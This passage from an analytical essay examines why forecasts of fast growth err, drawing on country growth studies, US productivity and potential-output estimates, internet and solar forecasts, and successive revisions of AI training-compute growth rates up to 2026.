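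Pritchett and Summers also list all 28 episodes in their data in which a country's growth exceeded 6% a year for at least eight years. The median episode lasted nine years. Twenty-one had ended, 19 of them in slower growth; the two exceptions were Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. Median growth in the period that followed was 2.1%, about the world average. These figures describe what happens once growth shifts, but they don't show when a current episode will end. The procedure for finding episodes also excludes growth spurts shorter than eight years.

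For China, the choice of method changes the forecast by a factor of about three. If growth continues at its 2000–2010 rate, the economy reaches $60 trillion in 2033. One of Pritchett and Summers's regressions predicts growth of 3.9% a year per person, which gives an economy of about $20 trillion. They call 7% growth a two-standard-deviation event.

China's official statistics allow a partial check. Growth per person averaged between 5 and 6% a year in the decade to 2023, far below the 9.7% of the earlier decade and slightly above the 5.0% that their ten-year regression predicts. Regression to the mean was therefore much more accurate than extrapolation, though hardly any professional forecasters were extrapolating. The IMF, for example, had already forecast a slowdown to 6.5% per person for 2014–18, which was about right on the official figures.

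A weak link between past and future growth shows that extrapolation would be biased, but whether forecasters are biased depends on how much they extrapolate. Pritchett and Summers measure this for the IMF's October 2013 forecasts of 185 countries. When they regress the forecasts for 2014–18 on growth in the previous decade, the slope is 0.48. When they regress actual growth in 2004–08 on growth in 1993–2002, it is 0.26. The IMF seemed to expect nearly twice as much persistence as the historical record supports. But the standard errors are 0.07 and 0.13, so if the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.5 times its own standard error and could plausibly be due to chance.

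They also find that booms persist more than busts. On average since 1980, the coefficient was 0.44 for countries that had been growing faster than the mean and 0.07 for those growing more slowly, although the difference had disappeared in the most recent years. At 0.44, a country growing four percentage points above the mean would keep a little under two of those points over the next decade. On this evidence, cutting a forecast all the way back to the long-run average after a boom would make it too low.

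### Forecasts for nearly every country

Ho and Mauro have more direct evidence on forecasters. Staff at the IMF and the World Bank regularly project 20 years of growth for low-income countries to judge whether those countries can carry their debts. Ho and Mauro collected 308 such projections for 70 countries, made from 2006 to 2013, and fitted a line to the first ten years of projected growth. The line has an intercept of 2.2 and a slope of 0.37, and the table compares it with the historical relationship above.

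| Growth in the last decade | Typical staff projection | Historical pattern | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.9 points |
| 2.4% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.1 points |
| 6% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 1.3 points |

The projections are too high by historical standards everywhere, and somewhat more so after fast growth. But about 0.9 of the 1.3 points in the last row would be there even for a country that hadn't grown at all, so most of this optimism has nothing to do with booms. Staff expected fast growers to keep growing fast and slow growers to recover.

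A projection above the historical pattern may still prove correct if growth improves. Ho and Mauro therefore compared the IMF's five-year forecasts for 188 countries from 1990 to 2012 with actual outcomes. The forecasts were too high by an average of 0.06 percentage points for the current year, 0.2 for the next year, 0.3 for the year after and 0.34 for three to five years ahead.

The median error at five years is also 0.34 points, so the typical forecast was too high. This is evidence against the explanation that forecasters were describing a normal future and the average error came from a few countries that then had wars or banking crises. In that case, the typical forecast would have been about right.

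A mechanical forecast based on regression to the mean had a median error of less than 0.1 points at every horizon. It had an unfair advantage because Ho and Mauro estimated its coefficients on data up to 2010, which include many of the outcomes it was supposed to predict.

Ten-year forecasts have an even worse record. The IMF (2019) reports that global growth fell short of the forecast made a decade earlier in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. Those forecasts were made between 1998 and 2008, mostly good years for the world economy, which is consistent with forecasters being too optimistic in booms. But the same financial crisis and its aftermath affected all eleven years, so they are closer to one observation than to eleven, and the IMF itself describes the period as an unusual run of bad shocks.

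However, Ho and Mauro also found that forecasts were more pessimistic relative to the outcome when a country's economy had been above trend in the year before the forecast, by about 0.2 to 0.3 points for each percentage point above trend. Forecasts for economies below trend were more optimistic, because forecasters expected recoveries too soon. So in an ordinary cyclical boom, forecasters tended, if anything, to overestimate the coming slowdown.

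Ho and Mauro consider this compatible with their main result, because the regression holds other factors constant. The regression also compares countries within the same year, so it can show that a boom in Chile didn't lead forecasters to favour Chile over Peru, but it can't show what happens when the whole world booms at once. This limits its use for AI, which is a single field where most of the important series rise together.

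Some of the optimism probably comes from how the forecasts are used. Forecasts for countries about to enter an IMF lending programme were about half a point more optimistic than those for other countries. A programme has to look workable on paper, and higher growth makes debts look easier to repay. Forecasts for fuel exporters were about 0.8 points more pessimistic, presumably because few people foresaw how far oil prices would rise in the 2000s.

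### Potential output after 2007

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress, repeatedly had to lower its estimates of potential output after the financial crisis. Its February 2014 report, quoted in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*, shows that a newer projection of potential output in 2017 was 7.3% below the one from January 2007.

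The recession seems to explain less than half of the cut to estimated potential GDP. *Potential Output Revised Downwards* (2014), a post on an economics teaching blog, attributes about 65% of the cut to correcting earlier overestimates of trend growth. Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* puts a later, larger cut at about 9% and links about half of it to trends that began before the recession. According to CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*, which starts from an earlier forecast, the CBO expected in 2005 that potential GDP would grow by 58% between 2000 and 2015, but by 2015 it had lowered this to 38.5%.

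The way the CBO estimates trends may be part of the reason. According to Coibion and colleagues, it takes the average growth of each input, such as hours worked or productivity, over the current business cycle and the previous one, then projects that average forward. In 2005 those two cycles covered the whole productivity boom of the late 1990s but only the last few slow years before it.

Coibion and colleagues have good evidence that real-time estimates of potential output err in both directions. They tracked how these estimates responded to shocks whose effects on output economists can identify separately. So although a boom seems to have inflated the estimates discussed so far, a lower estimate isn't necessarily better.

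Unexpected changes in interest rates and government spending affect output only temporarily, so they shouldn't change potential output. Yet official estimates of it gradually moved in the same direction as output. Productivity shocks have lasting effects and should change the estimates immediately, but this took several years. After oil shocks, which lowered output persistently, the estimates moved the wrong way. Ramey (2018), who discussed the work at its presentation, called the demonstration convincing.

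Coibion and colleagues could reproduce nearly all of this by applying a one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter to GDP as first published. Official estimates involve a great deal of expert judgment, yet they behave like a slow moving average of recent growth, which includes part of any boom or slump.

Their own methods, which use other data to separate lasting shocks from temporary ones, imply that US output was 5 to 10 percentage points further below potential in 2017 than in 2007. If so, the CBO cut its estimates of potential output too far, and its 2007 projection was less wrong than the 7.3% suggests. The size of the gap is uncertain because these methods also rest on assumptions, but it would be unwise to treat the whole downward revision as proof of earlier optimism.

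### US productivity growth, up and down

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is useful here because its trend changed direction more than once. In the US, it grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, slowed to 1.5% in the 1970s and returned to nearly 3% in the late 1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004; journal version 2007) collected what economists said about the trend at the time.

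In 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, expected productivity to grow by 2.8% a year in the long run. It lowered this to 2.4% in 1974, to 2.1% in 1977 and to 1.5% in 1979. For most of the decade its estimates were too high.

Growth estimates made during the 1990s boom were too low. The next table gives the estimates of the CBO, the Council and the Survey of Professional Forecasters at the start of each year, in per cent.

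| | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Economists now date the acceleration to about 1995. Two years into it, the CBO's and the professional forecasters' estimates were slightly lower than before it started, and the Council's was the same. After four years the Council had barely changed its estimate, but it then raised it by 0.7 points in a single year. All three estimates fell after the recession of 2001, although in retrospect the underlying trend was still close to 3%.

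Why so slow? Edge and colleagues point out that productivity growth normally varies from year to year by about as much as the trend changed in either episode. They show that a simple rule follows the published estimates closely:

new trend estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

This is the Kalman filter from the previous section, without a separate level. Their main value for the gain is 0.115 a year, based on Stock and Watson's work on GDP. At that gain, the estimate takes almost six years to reflect half of a lasting change. They also use gains of 0.08 and 0.22, at which this takes about eight and three years respectively. The evidence for any particular value is weak, and in one study they cite, the 90% interval for the gain includes zero.

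The boom ended at about the time forecasters had finished adjusting to it, and again they took a while to notice. Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown* summarises industry-level research that dates the resurgence from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, with slow growth afterwards. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, dates the slowdown to around 2004, several years too early for the financial crisis to have caused it. Yet in 2005, according to CEPR, the CBO expected potential output in the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy, to grow by 3.43% a year from 2000 to 2015. Ten years later it put the figure at 2.45%.

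### Slow learning or optimism?

A forecaster who learns slowly makes errors in both directions, even without being optimistic. The next table uses invented numbers with no noise. Trend growth starts at 1.5%, jumps to 3% for ten years and then drops back. The forecaster uses the rule above with a gain of 0.115.

| End of year | Estimated trend | Growth in the following year | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
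| 2 | 1.8% | 3.0% | +1.2 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.8 |
| 10 (last year of the boom) | 2.6% | 1.5% | −1.1 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 1.5% | −0.8 |
| 15 | 2.1% | 1.5% | −0.6 |

At the end of year 10 the estimate is below the trend growth rate of the boom and well above the growth that follows. The forecaster's estimates were too low for ten years, and they peaked at the end of the boom only because she was slow to revise them. Her errors show a delay rather than a bias towards high numbers, though a critic in year 15 would blame boom-time enthusiasm.

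Slow learning fits the US productivity record better than optimism does. Economists took four or five years to accept the acceleration of 1995, which optimists would have accepted early. Slow learning also fits the Federal Reserve staff's tendency to follow one revision with another in the same direction. It can be reasonable to adjust a forecast only a little after each new observation when the data are noisy and real changes are rare.

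Slow learning doesn't explain the IMF forecasts. In low-income countries, growth per person rose from 0.7% a year in the 1980s to 1.2% in the 1990s and 3.1% in the 2000s. Slow learners should have been too pessimistic about these countries, but IMF staff projected growth above even the historical pattern. Slow learning also doesn't explain why the bias grows with the forecast horizon or why it is larger for countries about to borrow. People who estimate the productivity trend of a single well-studied economy seem mostly to learn slowly, while those who project growth for countries with debts to repay seem to be also optimistic.

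If slow learning is the main problem, the age of the boom matters a lot when judging an estimate, because early estimates will be too low and late ones will be more exposed to a reversal. If the main problem is general optimism, it would make sense to subtract about the same amount from any estimate made during the boom.

### Internet traffic and solar panels

Technology forecasts have been wrong by much more, also in both directions. In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Executives at UUNET, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, promoted the claim, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in *The Emerging Digital Economy* in April 1998.

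Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, checked the claim against the available network data in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). They estimated that traffic on the main US networks had grown about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when many people first started using the web, and had roughly doubled each year before and after that. The claim was therefore close to the truth for about two years, but people were still repeating it in 2000, some four years after the surge had ended.

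The delay mattered because the error compounded. Over the four years from the end of 1996, traffic doubling every 100 days would grow about 25,000-fold, whereas traffic doubling every year would grow 16-fold. Telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay long-distance fibre, and much of it was still unused when the industry collapsed. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. The traffic claim wasn't the only cause. Better equipment let each fibre carry far more data, rival companies had built networks for the same customers, and WorldCom had falsified its accounts.

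The surge left traffic permanently higher, but growth went back to its earlier rate. Forecasters mistook the one-time rise in traffic for a lasting rise in its growth rate. Slow learning could explain some of the four years, but probably not all. The companies selling network capacity also had good reasons to keep using the old number, and most outsiders had no traffic data to contradict them.

For solar power, by contrast, forecasts were too low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Through most of the 2010s, its central scenario showed annual installations of solar panels staying fairly level or rising slowly from their current level. The world installed about 17 gigawatts in 2010 and more than 100 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. The IEA repeatedly raised its projections, and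 each time installations overtook them. In the Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression, this would be severe under-reaction.

The IEA replies that its scenarios work out the consequences of existing and announced policies and aren't forecasts. That is fair, but many readers used them as forecasts, and governments' policies became more generous partly because solar panels kept getting cheaper. A forecaster in 2010 who insisted that growth would regress to the mean would have made a similar mistake.

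In hindsight, the two cases seem to differ because the pool of first-time internet users is limited, while each doubling of solar production lowered costs and created new demand, but Pritchett and Summers warn against putting much faith in explanations of this kind. They recall that in the late 1980s many observers attributed Japan's growth to its industrial policy and the close ties between its companies. Ten years later, the conventional view of those same features was nearly the opposite.

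### How selection makes fast growth look faster

Forecasts of fast-growing things can also disappoint even when nobody estimates badly, because recent fast growth is what draws people's attention to a series.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst tracks 100 technologies whose trend growth rates average 20% a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Temporary surges and lulls add or subtract a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 5 points. She measures each technology's growth correctly and uses it as her estimate of the trend. These estimates are unbiased across all 100 because the surges and lulls average out. But if both kinds of variation are normally distributed, the highest measured growth rate will be about 38% on average, while the trend rate of that technology will average only 29%. The nine-point difference comes from temporary surges, because a technology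 is much more likely to come first in a year when it is having one.

The correction is to shrink each estimate towards the group average:

expected trend = group average + share × (measured growth − group average)

share = variance of trends ÷ (variance of trends + variance of surges and lulls)

In the example the share is one half. The coefficients of about 0.3 for countries serve the same purpose, although they also reflect real changes in trend between decades. Pritchett and Summers compare the effect to the "curse" of appearing on the cover of *Time* magazine. Public figures appear on the cover at the height of their success, and their careers often decline afterwards even though the cover didn't cause the decline.

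A biased forecaster errs in the same direction across all the series she covers, whereas selection affects only the series that somebody singled out. Selection can't explain Ho and Mauro's results, because they used every country with data and found optimism about slow-growing countries too. But selection may well explain a good part of the public excitement about Japan in the 1980s.

Looking only at countries that are rich today can also make extrapolation seem more reliable than it is. Pritchett and Summers note that someone in 1916 who extended Denmark's growth of 1.9% a year would have predicted its income per person in 2010 to within about 1%. But today's rich countries are, more or less by definition, the ones whose growth continued. Denmark's growth rate was also already close to the world average, so regression to the mean would have given nearly the same forecast.

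The internet and solar cases also have this problem. Both are famous because the forecasts failed so badly. They show that large errors can happen in either direction, but not how often each kind happens. Measuring that would require a list of fast-growing technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

The same gap makes AI forecasts hard to correct. Shrinking an estimate requires a comparison group. Economists have 142 countries over six decades, but AI capabilities have no obvious equivalent. Using technologies in general as the comparison group would have produced a bad forecast for solar power. Part of the selection problem is easier to handle. A forecaster who extends whichever benchmark has risen fastest will tend to overestimate progress, and a combined index such as the ECI reduces that risk. But the index doesn't correct for the selection of AI itself, which people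 are forecasting because it has grown so quickly.

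## How estimates of training-compute growth were revised

The growth rate of training compute is AI's clearest example of an estimate that researchers made during a boom and others later revised. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, put the doubling time since 2012 at 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. Most estimates since 2022 lie between fourfold and fivefold a year. The fall comes partly from how people measured growth and partly from a real slowdown among the largest models.

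### The 2018 estimate

Amodei and Hernandez plotted the training compute of 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. The early ones include AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, and the last two are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play board games. They chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

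Where possible, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP.) The estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

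The 3.4-month doubling time comes from the slope of the best-fitting line through these points on a logarithmic scale. Comparing only AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero gives the same answer, since AlphaGo Zero used over 300,000 times as much compute, which is 18 doublings in 61 months. Comparing AlexNet with Google's translation system from September 2016 gives 3.5 months. However, OpenAI multiplied its compute estimate for the translation system by about 32, a guess meant to allow for extra training data. Without this guess, the doubling time would be 5.5 months.

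Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years if companies had enough reason to pay, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. They also wrote that cost and physics would eventually limit it. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware.

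The post also contained a reason to suspect that some of the growth was temporary. Most of the plotted results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs (the graphics chips most developers use to train AI), while the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Going from one chip to 100 is cheap when chips are plentiful and each costs little compared with a research budget, but another hundredfold increase means buying 10,000 chips.

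### How long could anyone pay for it?

Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated when the trend would become unaffordable. He assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute use was growing tenfold a year, but the price of compute was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he expected the cost of the largest experiment to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a technology company able to spend $20 billion could sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, could sustain it for five to six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years.

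In his conversion, Carey mistakenly uses the number of years needed for tenfold growth as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this makes the two spending limits arrive a few months earlier but doesn't change his conclusion that the trend could last ten years at most.

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with cloud prices. At about $450 per petaflop/s-day, a model on the 2018 trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. The cost would match that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and exceed the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027, because compute on the trend line doubles seven times in those two years.

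Chips would run out even sooner. In the CSET report, Lohn and Musser calculated that by December 2025, training a single model on the trend line would require every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay this by only one year. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

GPT-3's training compute was well below the trend line. They put the line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day OpenAI released the model, which used about 3,600. The next table extends their version of the line from that date and compares it with later estimates of actual compute.

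| Model | Compute on the 2018 line | Estimated compute used | Line ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP | 3×10²³ FLOP | about 6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP | 2×10²⁵ FLOP | about 80 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 4.7×10²⁹ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | about 900 |

Brockman's prediction for the five years ending in 2023 was too high by a factor of roughly 80 on this line. Extending the same growth rate from AlphaGo Zero instead of from the line gives a forecast for March 2023 that is about 4,400 times too high, because both the slope and the starting level were inflated. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, while the line's value for October 2017 is only about 35.

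Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend couldn't last, but it didn't end because of money. Carey calculated that if the trend continued, private companies would reach $20 billion for a single experiment in 2022. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, cost around $400 million, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price. Such calculations give the latest date by which a trend must end, and Carey noted that it might end sooner.

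Lohn and Musser also estimated the training compute for GPT-4, which they defined as a model with a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3. Their figure of at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days was about twice Epoch AI's later estimate for the real GPT-4. They were less accurate about what would follow the break, expecting progress to depend far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or just over fourfold a year.

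### More models and a longer record

Alex Lyzhov (2021) found in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Continuing the earlier trend would have required about 100 times GPT-3's compute.

But so few models were at the top of the compute range that the apparent end of growth depended partly on the estimate for one of them, AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation assumed 600 agents training for 14 days each and got 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov read an ambiguous sentence in DeepMind's blog post differently, used 12 agents training for 44 days, and got 2×10²³. Another reader then pointed out that he had confused chips with boards,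 which lowered the figure to 6×10²², a fortieth of the original.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used a much larger dataset of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022. They then re-ran the analysis on the period OpenAI had covered, which helps separate the possible reasons why their estimate differed from OpenAI's.

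| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–17, 15 models | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2012–17, 31 models | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2012–22, over 90 models | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2010–24, all notable models | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2010–24, models in the top ten at release | 5.0 months | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, the same group after 2018, without two AlphaGo models | 5.8 months | 4.2× |

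Using twice as many models from the same years made little difference to the estimate, so Amodei and Hernandez had described their period well. But the 95% interval around the 3.7-month doubling time runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which means annual growth could have been anywhere from about 20-fold to less than fourfold. The data available in 2018 were therefore compatible with the rate that Sevilla and colleagues later found for the whole decade.

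Most of the change came from adding the years after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 4.5 months from December 2017 to February 2022, which is slower than the 3.7 months for the earlier period but faster than the 5.7 months for both periods together. Growth over the combined period can be slower than in either part because the fitted level of compute drops between them. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at 5×10¹⁹, a twentieth as much. The later sample has twice as many models in fewer years and probably includes more ordinary ones, so the drop doesn't mean that all developers cut their compute by that factor.

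Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that a single trend slowed slightly. The other, which they favour, is that in late 2015 companies began to train a separate class of very large models with much bigger budgets. OpenAI had combined the two classes, so the arrival of the large models looked like faster growth. On this view, growth in training compute for ordinary models didn't slow, with a doubling time of 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months after it.

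The second interpretation calls for caution because Sevilla and colleagues picked the large models by looking at the chart, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. Even under this interpretation, growth among the large models slowed. Their doubling time was 3.0 months up to the end of 2017 and 8.7 months afterwards, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. However, the first figure comes from only seven models, several of them versions of AlphaGo.

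### What AlphaGo did to the trend

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, used far more compute than any earlier model, and AlphaGo Zero held the record for almost four years. In the 2018 analysis, AlphaGo Zero was near the end of the data and far above the trend line, which made the fitted slope steeper and growth look too fast. By the 2022 analysis, both models were near the start of the large-model period, so they made the slope shallower and growth look too slow.

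Sevilla and colleagues estimated the doubling time of training compute among models that had set a record for it, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Without these two models, the doubling time from 2016 to 2022 was 7.5 months. With them, it was 8.5 months according to a table and about a year according to the text, and the 95% interval was 2.3 to 19.3 months, too wide to be much use. Removing the two models also increased the number of records from seven to nine, because later models no longer had to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate the sample.

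Part of the pause after 2017 was real. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, so the best-known projects seem to have become cheaper for a few years. They suggest possible causes including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a model across many processors, and budget limits. Companies may also have trained large models without disclosing them, in which case some of the pause would come from missing data.

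### Epoch AI's revision of 2024

By May 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 analysis. The estimated growth rate for all notable models barely changed, from 4.4-fold to 4.1-fold a year. For the period since the 2022 analysis, the estimate was 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Two more years of data were enough to confirm the long-run average but too little to tell whether growth had recently changed.

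The definition of the frontier mattered more. Under the old rule, a model counted as large if its compute was well above the average for its time. On the same data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, while the new top-ten rule gives 5.3-fold. Comparing an old-rule estimate with a new-rule one would therefore give a false impression of acceleration.

Epoch AI then tested whether the growth of training compute in frontier models had changed. It compared a single exponential with one whose growth rate changes at some date, and penalised the second for its extra flexibility. It repeated this on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, and the version with a break did better every time. Growth after the break was 4.2-fold a year without the two AlphaGo models, about the same as for notable models overall, and 3.3-fold with them. The break probably happened between late 2016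 and mid-2019.

This is the best evidence of a real change. However, a model can rank in the top ten more easily when the database contains few models, so the early frontier may include some ordinary systems and appear to start too low. Changing the cut-off to anywhere between the top 5 and the top 20 hardly affected the average growth rate, which suggests that the problem is small.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that developers in the early 2010s used much less compute than they could have. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could expand quickly on small GPU clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. This fits OpenAI's account of going from a handful of GPUs to 100, but Epoch AI says it isn't confident in the explanation.

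The largest language models went through a similar slowdown a few years later. Language models' training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but for the ten largest the rate fell to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. An estimate based only on OpenAI's five flagship GPT models would have been 10.9-fold a year, close to the 2018 figure. Selecting a fast-growing series that started small and was catching up can also mislead forecasters.

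### GPT-5 and the missing data for 2026

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first main GPT model that probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in training method. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), then improve it by training it on particular tasks (post-training). Until about September 2024, pre-training typically used 100 times as much compute as post-training. New techniques for training models to reason step by step then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it raises total compute by only 2%.

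Epoch AI estimates that these techniques gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it used a smaller one because the larger model would have required more experiments, more high-quality training data and more time, and its competitors were releasing strong models.

GPT-5's lower training compute is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. Epoch AI expected the reduction to be temporary because companies were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, after which further growth is expensive. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of data or training tasks could prevent this.

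The prediction was probably right. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs of an older type. OpenAI says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra isn't a modified version of an earlier model. But the number of GPUs alone doesn't give a reliable FLOP figure, because the calculation that Amodei and Hernandez used in 2018 also requires the length of the run and the utilisation.

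Lack of disclosure now makes the end-of-sample problem worse. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. Its trends page, updated in November, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year since 2020 for the five largest language models. But Epoch AI had written in May that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025, so that rate mostly describes growth up to then. If fivefold growth had continued from Grok 4, the largest run in September 2026 would have used about 3×10²⁷ FLOP, but the public data can't show whether any run was that large.

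Even a good estimate of the compute used in the largest training run may not describe the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly better than smaller competitors.

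### Training, experiments and inference

Training compute usually means the compute used in the final run that produces a released model. Developers also use compute for experiments and for inference, which is running finished models for users. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's analysis of press reports. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments instead of final runs. Spending on research and training compute was projected to rise to $9 billion in 2025, when OpenAI released a flagship model with a smaller final run. Someone who looked only at final runs would have seen a decrease in compute while OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was growing substantially.

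Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest for inference. The share for research and training had been larger in 2024, so growth in total compute overstates growth in the compute used to produce new models.

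| What is growing | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, five largest language models | 5× a year | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4× a year | 2023–25 |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× a year | since 2024 |

Frontier labs' compute can't grow faster than the world's total AI compute indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the chip supply. Fourfold growth could then continue only if investment in AI chips and data centres,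 which may be around $1 trillion in 2027, more than doubled every year.

Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, and this source of growth may also end. Epoch AI thinks a limit on run length could slow growth after 2027, unless developers compensate with more chips. Like Carey's calculation, these arguments show when a trend would reach a limit, but growth could slow well before then.

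### Company plans in 2026

Companies' plans offer some information about the period that training estimates don't yet cover. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts that its data-centre capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year in 2026 and 2027, down from threefold a year in 2024 and 2025.

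Anthropic sharply increased its compute commitments. In April it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, and it later agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its compute spending was reportedly set to rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter, so the increase in commitments looks more like a response to demand than a fixed long-term plan.

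The Colossus deal also shows why company announcements can't simply be added up. It gave Anthropic more compute and left xAI with less of its existing capacity, without changing the world's total, though xAI also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lohn and Musser had warned that shortages might raise the price of compute. When that happens, planned spending buys less growth than it appears to.

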